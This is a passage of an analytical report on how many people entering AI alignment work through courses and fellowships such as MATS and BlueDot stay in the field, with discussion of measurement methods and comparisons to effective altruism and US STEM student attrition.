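# Attrition among people entering AI alignment work, and what research on STEM retention predicts

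## Who enters alignment work, and what counts as leaving

Alignment work is paid or funded work on making AI systems safe and controllable. Most people who do it call it AI safety, a somewhat broader term that also covers governance (the laws, standards and institutions around AI). Newcomers mostly arrive through short courses and research fellowships run by non-profits and AI companies. An alignment entrant is someone who has finished such a course or fellowship and is trying to work in the field.

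Attrition is the share of a starting group that has left by a given time, and retention is the share that remains. Either figure is hard to interpret without knowing when the count began and what counted as staying, and organisations in this field differ on both.

### The route in

The usual first step is a free online course. BlueDot Impact, which has more than 10,000 alumni, runs courses of 25 to 40 hours that people take in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Its technical course takes 30 hours, in small groups, over six days or six weeks, according to its *Technical AI Safety* page. Participants are unpaid, but they don't have to leave a job to take it. Some people then do a part-time project with a mentor, usually unpaid, before applying for full-time places. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) arranges the programmes in a similar progression,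 from reading groups to competitive full-time places, though its author says each programme's position is rough.

A fellowship is a selective, funded research placement under a mentor, lasting weeks or months. MATS, one of the largest, offers 12 weeks in Berkeley or London from January 2027 at $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. Its autumn 2026 programme ran for ten weeks at $5,000 a month. Pivotal, in London, runs for nine weeks. The AI company Anthropic takes fellows for four months, at $3,850 a week according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing, and the *Astra Fellowship* in Berkeley lasts five months at $8,400 a month. OpenAI began a pilot fellowship in September 2026.

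Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026) that the median MATS fellow is 27. He said about 20% of fellows have no bachelor's degree yet and about 15% already hold a doctorate.

Most fellows continue into an extension instead of going straight to a job. Kidd said about 75% of MATS fellows do so. MATS now pays them $7,680 a month for a further six to twelve months, and accepts more than 80% of those who apply. Pivotal offers extensions of up to six months and granted about 90% of extension requests in its last cohort.

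Short grants do a similar job for people outside a fellowship. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* range from $20,000 to $200,000, with a decision in about two weeks. The organisation has made 84 of them, totalling $5.3 million and averaging about $63,000. It has also made 1,359 "rapid grants", which average about $3,200 based on the totals on its *Grants* page, so they pay for projects more than living expenses. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving describes how Alexandra Souly, a software engineer at Microsoft, decided to change careers after taking a BlueDot course. A grant let her quit and paid for a master's degree. Examples in *Career Development and Transition Funding*, published when Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy, ranged from three months for a management consultant to a year's sabbatical for a professor.

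The next step, for those who reach it, is a staff job. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that a junior software engineer at a leading AI company might start at around $350,000 a year, without taking a pay cut to work on safety. Non-profits pay less, and their salaries vary considerably. He put most roles at METR, which evaluates AI models, above $300,000, and research scientists at FAR.AI at roughly $100,000 to $170,000. He was speaking from memory, so these figures are rough.

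Someone who takes a six-week course, a 12-week MATS fellowship and a full year's extension spends more than 16 months in temporary programmes and receives about $111,000 in stipends. Those 16 months don't include time spent waiting for a programme to start. Applications for the MATS programme that starts on 19 January 2027 closed more than four months earlier, on 6 September 2026.

### How many people

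The best available estimate, from Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), is that 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows will finish in 2026. Żurek's separate guess for governance fellowships is in the mid-hundreds. Both figures rest on research that was unpublished at the time, so outsiders could not check them. If they are even roughly right, they are large for a field in which BlueDot Impact estimates only a few thousand people work.

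The count also covers places, not people, and some people fill more than one, so the number of distinct new people is somewhat lower. Pivotal, for instance, lists Anthropic's fellowship among the destinations of its alumni. The programmes that publish the most cover a small part of the total. MATS's Summer 2026 cohort, its largest so far, had 120 fellows, about one in twenty of the year's estimated finishers.

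Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, by Żurek's count. Pivotal typically takes about 3%, and Kidd thought that Anthropic took about 2%. MATS accepts a slightly higher share. Of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026, 1,991 passed the first screen, 804 reached mentor review, and 126 (5.7%) received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Demand and places have both grown, and one commenter under *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guesses that acceptance rates have therefore held steady for about two years, citing Pivotal's growth from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

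With a 3% acceptance rate, fellowship alumni are an unusual group, so what happens to them later is weak evidence about the far larger number of people who finished a course, applied a few times and were rejected. The rate does not mean that the field shuts out 97% of the people who want to join, because the same people apply to several programmes.

### Four outcomes under one word

People who talk about attrition from alignment work may have any of four things in mind.

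Some entrants finish a course or fellowship, apply for posts without getting one, and eventually take other work. Kidd says employers have money and want to hire but find few applicants who meet their bar, and *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes how repeated rejection discourages people until they stop trying. These entrants have not quit an alignment job, and whether there are enough posts matters more in their case than whether they like the work.

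Others leave the field. They worked on alignment for a time, in a position or on a grant, and now write unrelated software, teach, or study something else.

Others move to work that makes AI more capable. They may keep the same skills, city and even employer, since the large AI companies do both kinds of work. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous may consider this worse than leaving for banking. The two kinds of work are hard to separate, though, and a fellowship's name is not enough to tell which kind a fellow does. The Anthropic tracks listed in USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* include AI safety and AI security, but also reinforcement learning (training a model by reward) and "ML Systems & Performance".

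Some people change employers within the field. Their old employer has to recruit a replacement, but the field has not lost a researcher. Fellowships lead to such moves by design because they are temporary.

Dana, an invented entrant, finishes a fellowship in August 2023 and works on a funded extension until June 2024. She then lives on savings while she applies for jobs. In December 2024 a small non-profit hires her to test AI models for dangerous behaviour. In February 2026 she moves to a large AI company, where she spends four days a week training its next model to write better code and one day on safety tests.

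Suppose that in September 2026 her old fellowship asks whether she works in AI safety. She truthfully says yes and is counted as retained. A researcher who requires alignment to be her main paid task counts her as lost. The non-profit also counts her as lost, and would have done so even if she had gone to a pure safety team. Someone who reads only her online profile sees the name of a company with a well-known safety group and has to guess. The date of the count also matters. In September 2024 she had no post and no grant, so she would have been counted as a leaver three months before she came back.

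Published figures differ in these ways. On its website, MATS counts alumni "working in AI alignment, transparency, and security", and Kidd's figure includes independent researchers living on grants. Constellation, which runs Astra, counts full-time AI safety roles. Anthropic reports how many fellows joined Anthropic itself to work on safety. BlueDot Impact counts "impactful roles" within six months of a course. Fellowships commonly report that three-quarters or more of their alumni are still in the field, but they do not all measure the same thing.

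### From yearly exits to the share remaining

The annual exit rate is the share of those still present at the start of a year who leave during it. Write h1 for the rate in the first year, h2 for the second, and so on. The share of the original group that remains after t years is then

S(t) = (1 − h1)(1 − h2)...(1 − ht)

Suppose 200 people start and the exit rates for the first three years are 25%, 20% and 10%. After one year 150 remain, after two years 120, and after three years 108. The formula gives the same result, since 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.54 and 54% of 200 is 108. Each year's rate applies only to the people who remain, so adding the three rates would overstate the total loss as 55% instead of 46%. When the exit rate h is the same every year, the formula shortens to (1 − h)^t, where t is the number of years. A steady 10% a year therefore leaves 73% after three years and 59% after five.

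Fellowships rarely publish figures in this form. MATS gives one percentage for everyone who graduated before 2026, which mixes people a few months out with people several years out. In a growing programme, this makes retention look higher because recent graduates, who have had less time to leave, outnumber earlier ones. Suppose a programme with the invented exit rates above takes 100 people in its first year, 200 in its second and 400 in its third. When those cohorts are three years, two years and one year out, 54, 120 and 300 people remain, or 474 out of 700. The programme can truthfully report that 68% of its alumni remain, although its three-year retention is 54%. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, lists retention after one, two and three years as a question that its data might still answer.

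The formula has two weaknesses in this field. It treats every exit as final, so people like Dana, who leave for some months and return, make S(t) too low. Its result also depends on when the clock starts, even for the same set of careers. If the clock starts at the end of a course, everyone who never finds an alignment job counts as a first-year exit. If it starts on the first day of a staff job, the calculation excludes those people and retention looks much better.

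### What each kind of study can show

The simplest way to learn who has stayed is for a programme to send its alumni a follow-up survey. The programme can ask directly about what it wants to measure, such as the share of someone's week spent on alignment work. The main weakness is response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who do not. Suppose 100 of 200 alumni reply and 80 of them are still in the field. Retention among respondents is 80%, but if only 40 of the other 100 are still in the field, the true rate is 60%. Based on the replies alone, it could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. People who have left have less reason to answer an old programme's emails, so surveys probably overestimate retention.

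Administrative records, such as tax, payroll or enrolment files, avoid that problem because they cover everyone, whether or not they reply. They are good for exact dates and long follow-up, but their categories were designed for other purposes. A tax record would show Dana's employer and pay, but not which team she is on.

Studies based on publication records take everyone who first published in a given year and find the date of each person's last paper. This method is inexpensive and works across countries and decades. But it counts anyone who stops publishing as having left, so it can't distinguish someone who gave up research from someone who moved into management or to a company that publishes little.

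Interviews can reveal why a person left and in what order things happened, which payroll files do not record. They are a poor way to establish how common a reason is, because interviewers talk to only a few dozen people, often volunteers. People also tend to make their account of a decision neater once they have made it.

All of these describe what happened to a group. It is harder to establish whether a fellowship, a grant or a mentor *caused* people to stay, because outcomes can differ due to who was admitted rather than what a programme did for them. This is called the selection effect. MATS picks about one applicant in eighteen. People with that much ability and determination might well have found alignment jobs anyway, so retention could be high even if the fellowship had no effect.

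A natural experiment avoids this problem when chance or an administrative rule, rather than a researcher, decided who was affected. If a budget dispute delays payments to some research groups but not others, and the timing is unrelated to the groups' quality, then a later gap between them probably comes from the delay. The argument fails if the affected groups were already different, so researchers spend most of their effort in such a study checking whether they were.

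In a near-miss comparison, researchers compare applicants just above a cut-off score with those just below it. Someone who scored 81 and got a grant is probably much like someone who scored 79 and did not, so the grant should account for most of the later difference between them. The result applies only to people near the cut-off and may not hold for much stronger or weaker applicants. Alignment fellowships already have applicants who could be compared this way. For summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. The waitlisted applicants would make a rough comparison group, since mentors' rankings are less tidy than a single score.

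A randomised trial assigns people to an intervention or a comparison group by chance. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average in talent, savings, confidence and everything else, measured or not. This makes it the strongest design for showing cause. However, it tests only one programme on the people who agreed to take part, and response bias can still arise if people in the comparison group stop answering the follow-up questions.

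## Follow-up surveys and counts of alignment entrants

Several programmes have tried to find out what their participants did afterwards. MATS has been more open than most, but even its most complete published survey got responses from fewer than half of the alumni it covered.

### The MATS survey of 2024

In early and mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes about their careers. The programmes ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, so alumni had finished at most a little over two years earlier, and some less than a year earlier. Seventy-two people answered, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. Of the 72, 49% said they were "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which gives the 78% that MATS put at the top of its report. One respondent (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, which means making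 AI systems more powerful.

Those answers are more than two years old and don't describe the field today. They are still worth working through, because MATS published the response rate, so anyone can calculate how far off the 78% might be. Let r be the response rate, p the retention among people who replied, and q the retention among people who did not. Retention in the whole group is then

R = rp + (1 − r)q

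With r = 0.46 and p = 0.78, this becomes R = 0.36 + 0.54q. Nobody knows q.

| Non-respondents still in alignment work (q) | All alumni still in alignment work (R) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 78% | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

The share of alumni who remained was between 36%, if all of the roughly 85 non-respondents had left, and 90%, if all of them had stayed. Both extremes seem about equally unlikely.

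A correction to the report gives a small hint that its survey undercounted alumni working on capabilities. MATS knew of three such alumni from these programmes, but two of them first answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Including them would have raised the capabilities share from 1.4% to 4.1%. MATS considered that figure misleading because several other late respondents were also missing from the data. That objection is fair, and two people are very weak evidence, but late respondents are often the best available proxy for people who never reply.

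The 78% also depends on counting independent research as equivalent to a job. Counting only jobs and internships gives 49% of respondents, and a possible range of 23% to 77% for all alumni. Few respondents had been hired through an ordinary process. Since leaving MATS, 54% had applied for a job and passed the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. That is at most 25 people, some of whom may have taken jobs outside alignment.

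The categories had to cover a wide range of situations described by respondents. One respondent was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford and continuing research begun at MATS. Another had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College and was trying to turn a MATS idea into a thesis project. A third was a postdoctoral researcher working on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time.

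### Five months after an extension

People who stay on after a fellowship have passed a further round of selection, so their results should be better than average. MATS followed up one such group, the 36 of 50 applicants who got into the extension that ran from April to July 2024. To get in, they needed a mentor's endorsement, a research plan that outside assessors approved, and funding they had raised themselves.

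MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36 about five months after the extension ended. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no paid position of any kind. Depending on what the other 18 were doing, between 31% and 81% of the whole group were working full-time on safety.

Six of the 18 were independent researchers and four were doing doctorates. According to the report's summary, only one worked at a technical safety organisation. A later passage gives the share at "established orgs" as about 17%, perhaps because that figure includes employers of every kind. One had co-founded a new research organisation, Decode Research.

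Participants had hoped for different outcomes. In a survey of 16 people near the end of the extension, about 43% named a job at an existing safety organisation as their first choice. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did so for safety work. One person joined such a company in a technical role outside safety, and at least one person who had aimed to join one was unemployed. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to its own failure to prepare people for leaving, and partly to there being fewer posts than people who wanted them.

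With only 18 respondents, each person accounts for almost six percentage points, so the unemployment figure could easily be half as high or twice as high in another cohort. The follow-up still shows that people could pass two rounds of selection, stay committed, and have no income five months later.

### Where the 80% comes from

In autumn 2025, while recruiting for its next programme, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It repeated the figure as "about 80%" when recruiting for summer 2026, and by then it counted 446 fellows in total. MATS did not explain in either announcement how it calculated the figure, how many alumni it failed to trace, or whether it counted independent research as working in the field.

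MATS may well have used a better method for the later figure. When a reader of the 2024 report asked about jobs at AI companies, MATS replied that it was looking up where each person worked, since the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. If the 80% comes from those lookups, people who ignore surveys would no longer distort it much. But the definition had also widened to include security, and the later figure covers more cohorts, so the difference between 78% and 80% is weak evidence about whether retention changed.

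Christopher Clay's count in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the only one to cover many fellowships at once. He collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who listed at least one of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which trains policy researchers. He used AI tools to help extract the data and judged by eye, without a formal definition, whether each person worked in AI safety. He estimated that about 80% did, and asked readers to treat the number as a rough indication.

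Two features of the sample probably inflate the figure. Some of the 647 were still in a fellowship when Clay counted them, so they could hardly have left the field. And a former fellow who now works in banking has less reason to mention a nine-week AI safety placement on a public profile than someone applying for safety jobs. Clay thought his profiles covered at most about half of all alumni. If they covered exactly half, retention across all alumni could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, almost as wide a range as for the MATS survey.

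A third of Clay's profiles are from MATS, so his 80% is not independent confirmation of MATS's 80%. When readers said his number was surprisingly high, Clay agreed that it would be surprising if every fellowship matched MATS.

The sources disagree more about moves into capabilities work. In the 2024 survey, 1.4% of respondents reported such a move. Clay estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5% of his profiles, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. This is an imperfect measure of capabilities work, because some of them may work in policy or security, and people can also work on capabilities at smaller firms. In MATS's longer-running career records, about eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. If 80% of alumni are in safety, that ratio implies about 10% in capabilities, seven times the share in the survey. Some of the gap may be due to people moving later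 in their careers, and some is probably due to people not wanting to tell their old programme.

### Following everyone who started a course

Fellowship figures cover people whom a mentor has already chosen. BlueDot Impact has followed a much less selected group, the participants in its 2022 AI alignment course. It made offers to 342 of 450 applicants (76%). From their applications, it estimated that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety.

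About two years later, BlueDot searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs that each of them was doing work motivated by AI safety, and sent out an alumni survey in January. It found that 37%, or about 127 people, were now working roughly full-time on AI safety. Even if all 18 of the original group had stayed, about 109 others had entered the field since.

BlueDot's figure mainly measures entry and shouldn't be compared directly with the 80% for fellowships. Its advantage over most of the other figures is that its denominator is everyone the course accepted.

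The course and fellowship figures can both be right if most people who leave do so early. Kidd writes that producing an alignment researcher takes a long time, "with a high drop-out rate", and gives this as a reason for MATS to focus on people who are already well on their way. A programme that selects people after most of the others have dropped out will report high retention, whether or not it helps them stay.

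The 37% does not show that the course brought 100 people into the field either. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that people take such a course because the subject already interests them, so the organisers can never know which of their later steps the course caused. The 2022 group also finished just as ChatGPT was making AI much more prominent, and some would surely have moved towards AI safety without any course.

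BlueDot now says that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months", without defining an impactful role, giving the number of graduates or describing how it checked. The figure is lower than 37%, but it covers a quarter of the time, and "impactful roles" could easily include jobs outside AI safety. People outside BlueDot therefore can't tell whether the course has become better or worse at getting people into the field.

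### Staying by moving between temporary posts

A sceptic could argue that retention of around 80% overstates how many alumni have found lasting jobs. Alumni could go from a fellowship to an extension, then to a grant, then perhaps to another fellowship, and be counted as "working in AI safety" at each follow-up. Without a lasting job, they may still leave when their money or patience runs out.

The 2024 survey gives this argument considerable support. Of the 78% MATS counted as still in the field, 29 percentage points were independent researchers, or 37% of that group. The rest included interns, so the share without a lasting job may have been higher. In the follow-up of the 2024 extension, six of the 15 people doing any safety work were independent researchers.

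One respondent to the MATS survey, who had been applying for safety jobs for years, wrote, "Working with short term grants is too stressful for me now". Most people in the MATS extension who were considering independent research worried about its stability. A few wondered whether joining MATS again was their best realistic option.

Extensions also keep people counted as retained for a while. After the summer 2025 programme, 75 of 98 MATS fellows continued into a six-month extension. Retention measured three months later would have been at least 77%, with almost all of the retained fellows on MATS's payroll or in its offices.

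Repeated fellowships matter much less. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 72 of the 647 people (11.1%) took another fellowship after the one Clay was tracking. The share was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge. Even if all 72 were still in temporary places when Clay looked, they would make up only about one in seven of the roughly 518 people he judged to be in AI safety.

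Clay's count is probably somewhat low, because people tend to omit less prestigious programmes from their profiles, and an extension of the same fellowship does not appear as a second one. Even doubling the count would leave most of the 80% unexplained. A second fellowship is also not necessarily a bad sign. One reader of Clay's analysis pointed out that changing careers may take one person three months and another six, so two fellowships in a row may simply be a longer transition.

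MATS's later figures suggest that more alumni have since found employers. In autumn 2025, MATS announced that more than 200 of its pre-2025 alumni were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. It had trained about 450 people by then, including 98 in summer 2025, so at most about 350 could have graduated before 2025. That means at least 57% of them were at an organisation, whereas 49% of respondents in 2024 reported a job or internship. The comparison is loose because the 2025 count might include people on temporary placements, such as a four-month fellowship at Anthropic.

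The sceptic seems to have been right about a large minority of early alumni, mostly because of independent research on grants. The published figures for later cohorts are too coarse to tell. Programmes could find out by adding one survey question about when respondents' current contract or funding ends.

### Would they have stayed anyway?

None of these figures measures a programme's effect. In September 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes reviewed what 17 of them had published about their own results. These included MATS, BlueDot Impact, Astra, Anthropic's fellowship, policy programmes smaller than GovAI's, such as Talos and Horizon, and AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme that started in 2018. The reviewer used AI to search for the material, then checked every figure against the live page.

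| What the programme publishes | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, randomisation or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its outcome figures | 2 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |

Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' own guesses. In the 2024 MATS survey, for example, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The combined figure does not show how many people chose "possibly", which is a much weaker answer.

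The highest figures tended to have the least published evidence. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, reports only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to AI safety or security work. Talos reports 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. Neither had published a full report on its results. Some organisations gave different figures for the same outcome on different pages, which the reviewer attributed to outdated numbers.

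Programmes with more money did not publish more evidence. BlueDot had raised $35 million but published its 25% figure without explaining the method. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme to have commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it, including the least favourable estimate. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, who may not have needed it to get into research.

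One reply was that the camp commissioned the assessment because it had trouble raising money, and that better-funded programmes had less need to persuade anyone. Coefficient Giving has also made detailed but unpublished assessments of MATS. These may reassure Coefficient Giving, but they don't help applicants or other donors. A funder choosing between grants is also asking a somewhat different question from whether a programme changed people's careers.

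Selection may explain much of the high retention. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without the stipend, which was then $4,800 a month. People willing to do full-time research unpaid are the most likely to have found another way into the field without the program.

Kidd answers that MATS tries to speed people up more than to convert them. Many of the applicants it rejects are capable researchers or engineers who can't find anything better. Without MATS, he argues, junior researchers would get a grant, move to a city with a research community and hope that a potential mentor answered their emails. This is plausible, and 24% of survey respondents said that MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month. If MATS saves people a year, a good evaluation should measure the time to a first job, because the share still in the field three years later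 could be the same with or without MATS.

Even a placement that would not have happened without the programme may add nothing to the field, if an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken the post. The reviewer pointed out that none of the 17 programmes had published anything on how often this happens. To find out, the programmes would have to ask employers who else was on the shortlist and what the employers would have done if the chosen person had not applied.

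### The proposal to follow up near misses

The reviewer proposed comparing applicants who narrowly missed admission with those who narrowly gained it, which would need no new cohort or survey. Most programmes score their applicants and keep the scores. They could search public profiles for people just above and just below the cut-off and record whether each was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second outcome. Programmes would need consent from past applicants, or a documented legal basis for using application data in this way, and would have to remove names before analysis.

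Some evidence suggests that applicants near the cutoff are about equally promising. One senior researcher rated 60 junior alignment researchers on a ten-point scale, first on an early impression and again on a later one. The average change was 0.05 points, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37. If the changes were independent and roughly bell-shaped, two people who started one point apart would end up in the opposite order about three times in ten. The two who later did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

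Sample size is a bigger difficulty. If MATS followed up its 126 offers and 63 waitlisted applicants from summer 2026 and found 80% of the first group and 60% of the second working in the field, the margin of error on that 20-point gap would be about 14 points either way. One cohort would therefore be enough to distinguish the effect from zero. A programme with 15 people in each group would have a margin of about 32 points, too wide to distinguish the same gap from zero. The reviewer therefore recommended pooling data across programmes, although this would prevent each programme from being judged separately.

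Many applicants just below one programme's cut-off are just above another's, and pooling doesn't solve this problem. If someone MATS rejects goes to Pivotal instead, comparing them with someone MATS accepted measures the advantage of MATS over Pivotal. That could be close to zero even if both programmes do a great deal of good. The study would have to record who did another fellowship and, ideally, compare people who got into a fellowship with people who got into none.

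Someone who had rated hundreds of candidates for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, raised a different objection. They argued that the camps are mainly for the best three of about 15 participants, who may go on to achieve more than the other 12 combined, so comparing the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates leaves out the people who matter most. The reviewer replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference near the cut-off. Both could be right. The near-miss result would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

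A randomised trial would avoid some of these problems, and commenters on the review suggested that MATS run one by drawing lots among its strongest applicants. Kidd asked what MATS would gain from results that take 6 to 18 months to arrive. He thinks AI may match human abilities within a few years, and mentors, who volunteer their time, choose their own fellows and would not accept a lottery. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up people whom MATS turned down two years ago, which would not alter any cohort or take up any mentor's time.

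A programme that ran such a study on its own data could choose not to publish a bad result. Publishing the outcome definition and the planned analysis beforehand would make that harder, as would having someone classify the careers without knowing who was admitted. The review has already prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that includes a response rate, a cost per outcome and an attempt to allow for people who did not reply. ML4Good also said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

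### Longer follow-ups from effective altruism

Alignment programmes are too young for long follow-ups. The closest group with a longer record is effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good they can using evidence and reasoning. Many early alignment researchers came from it, and people enter it in a similar way, through reading groups, events and a change of career plan. They can leave it just as gradually.

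In 2018 the charity founder Joey Savoie went through 38 people he had known in the effective altruism movement about five years earlier. Somewhat under half of those who had been devoting roughly 50% of their time or money to it had drifted away, compared with more than half of those who had been devoting roughly 10%. In 2020 Benjamin Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed six samples of people in the movement and also found that those who had been more involved at the start were less likely to drop out.

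There are at least two possible explanations for why highly involved people leave less often. Involvement may itself make people stay, since someone whose job and friends are in the movement gives up more by leaving. Or the people most likely to leave may mostly do so before they become highly involved. Suppose that out of 100 newcomers, 50 have a 30% chance of leaving each year and 50 have a 5% chance. In the first year, 17.5% of the group leave. After three years about 60 remain, 43 of them from the group with the 5% chance, and in the fourth year only 12% leave, even though no individual's chance of leaving has changed.

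If involvement keeps people in the field, a programme could improve retention by giving newcomers a job and a community sooner. If the gradient is mostly due to early leavers dropping out of the sample, doing so might only delay newcomers' exit. Neither Savoie's list nor Todd's review can distinguish between these explanations.

Counts of acquaintances are also unreliable for estimating the size of the losses. With 38 people, an exit share near one half has a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 percentage points, and the difference between Savoie's two groups could easily be due to chance. He was also working from memory. People tend to remember those who stayed close to them, which would make losses look too small, but they also lose touch with some people who still donate or do useful work in another city, and may wrongly count them as having left.

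The EA Survey, a recurring questionnaire for people in effective altruism, doesn't rely on one person's circle. Respondents give the year they first got involved, so analysts can see whether the group from a given year shrinks between surveys. If 300 people in one survey said they had joined in 2015, and 180 said so in a survey four years later, that would suggest a loss of 40%. But the second survey may just have reached fewer people. Analysts have to adjust for that, which is difficult because people who have drifted away are the least likely to see the questionnaire.

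For alignment entrants, the difference in exit rates between the highly involved and less involved groups is more useful than the rates themselves. MATS alumni resemble the highly involved group, and people who have just finished an online course are closer to the less involved group, so a single exit rate would be wrong for both. The percentages carry over poorly because leaving effective altruism is different from leaving alignment work. A safety researcher at an AI company can stop calling herself an effective altruist, cancel her donations and stop going to meetings while still working on alignment.

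## Student records: leaving STEM majors and doctoral programmes

Universities record who enrolled, what they studied and whether they graduated, so researchers can follow students for years. Two groups of students are useful to compare with alignment entrants. Undergraduates who choose a STEM major (a main subject in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) are trying out a demanding field, and many later choose another. Doctoral students are closer to alignment entrants in age and daily work. They do research under a supervisor for modest pay, with no guarantee of a research job afterwards.

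### How researchers follow undergraduates

The standard US figure comes from a cohort study, which follows people who started at the same time. In 2003–04 the US Department of Education sampled about 90,000 students at 1,600 institutions, of whom about 19,000 were in college for the first time. Interviewers questioned these first-time students in 2004, 2006 and 2009. The department also requested transcripts from every institution they had attended, and got at least one for 91% of the students. Students who transferred therefore stayed in the data, whereas a single university's records would show only that they had left.

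Chen (2013), in *STEM Attrition*, used these data to follow about 7,800 people who began a bachelor's degree. Of those who chose a STEM major at any point, 48% had left STEM by spring 2009, 28% by switching to another subject and 20% by leaving college without any qualification. Among STEM entrants who began a two-year associate's degree, 69% left STEM.

Chen counted bachelor's students who were still enrolled in a STEM subject after six years among the 52% who stayed, and some of them presumably never finished. The 48% counted as leaving also excludes some early exits, because interviewers first asked about majors near the end of the first year. A student who chose physics in September and dropped it by February may never have been recorded as a STEM student.

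Mathematics lost 38% of its entrants, engineering 41%, the physical and life sciences 46% each, and computing 59%. Computing's figure was high mostly because 31% of its entrants left college altogether. The data don't show how many of those who left college did so for a programming job.

The newest national figures are for a younger group, a sample of pupils who were in ninth grade (aged about 14) in autumn 2009. *Persistence and Attrition in STEM Education and Training*, from the US government's centre for science statistics (NCSES), covers those who started college with a STEM major. By June 2021, 55% of them had completed a STEM qualification, 16% had completed one in another subject and 29% had none. Some of the 29% may still have been studying.

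The difference between this 55% and Chen's 52% does not show that retention has improved, because the two figures are calculated differently. NCSES counts psychology, social science and health as STEM, which Chen does not, and accepts certificates and two-year degrees, all of which raises its figure. It also requires people to have finished and includes students who started at two-year colleges, where far more people leave, and this lowers the figure. Nobody has published the same calculation for both cohorts.

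Comparisons within the newer cohort are safer. Of the students who scored in the top fifth on a grade 11 mathematics test, 71% completed a STEM qualification, compared with 34% of those in the bottom fifth. Preparation predicts who finishes, but 29% of the best-prepared students still did not finish in STEM.

### Other subjects lose as many students

Chen also calculated the share of students who left other subjects, but people often quote the 48% without those figures as evidence that something is wrong with how universities teach science.

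| Subject entered (bachelor's students) | Switched subject | Left college | Total who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and behavioural sciences | 28% | 17% | 45% |
| STEM | 28% | 20% | 48% |
| Business | 27% | 23% | 50% |
| Humanities | 33% | 23% | 56% |
| Health sciences | 35% | 22% | 57% |
| Education | 42% | 20% | 62% |

The differences between STEM, business and the social sciences are small enough to be due to chance. American undergraduate subjects normally seem to lose about half of their entrants over six years, whether or not they are STEM subjects. A high exit rate from a hard field is therefore weak evidence that its difficulty drives people out.

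The pattern was slightly different in a later cohort, which started college in 2011–12. *Beginning College Students Who Change Their Majors Within 3 Years of Enrollment* (2017), from the US education statistics agency NCES, reports that 35% of students who first declared a STEM major had changed major within three years, compared with 29% of those who first declared something else. The figure was 52% for mathematics and 28% for computing.

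Mathematics had the lowest attrition in Chen's data but has the highest rate of change here, and the reverse is true of computing. Much of this reversal is probably due to what each figure counts. NCES counts any change of major, even a move from mathematics to computer science, which keeps the student in STEM. It doesn't count students who leave college, which was the main way computing lost students in the older cohort. The two figures also cover different periods and different mixes of two-year and four-year students. Someone looking for a base rate for "leaving mathematics" could reasonably choose either 38% or 52%.

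The ranking can also depend on when the count begins. Whitcomb, Doucette and Singh (2026), in *Comparing major declaration, attrition, migration, and completion in physics with other STEM*, analysed ten years of records for 18,319 students at one large US public university. Most students there declare a major in their second year, but engineering students effectively declare on arrival, and computing students can't declare until they have completed five core courses. The attrition count therefore includes an engineering student who leaves after two courses but omits someone who gives up on computing just as early, because that person never declared the major.

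Whitcomb and colleagues found that physics had the highest attrition of any STEM major at that university. Students moved into and out of most STEM majors, but the movement in physics was almost entirely out. The researchers interpret this as a sign of an unwelcoming culture, including a belief that only brilliant men can do physics. That may be right, but enrolment records don't measure culture, and the same pattern could arise because physics courses build on each other and are hard to join late.

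### Strong students leave too

Fellowships choose people with good records, so the exit rate among strong students matters more here than the average. Chen (2015) estimated this rate for the same 2003–04 cohort in *STEM Attrition Among High-Performing College Students in the United States*. A student with six years of grades counted as a high performer if their yearly average was at least 3.5 out of 4 in five of those years and never fell below 2.5. About a fifth of students qualified.

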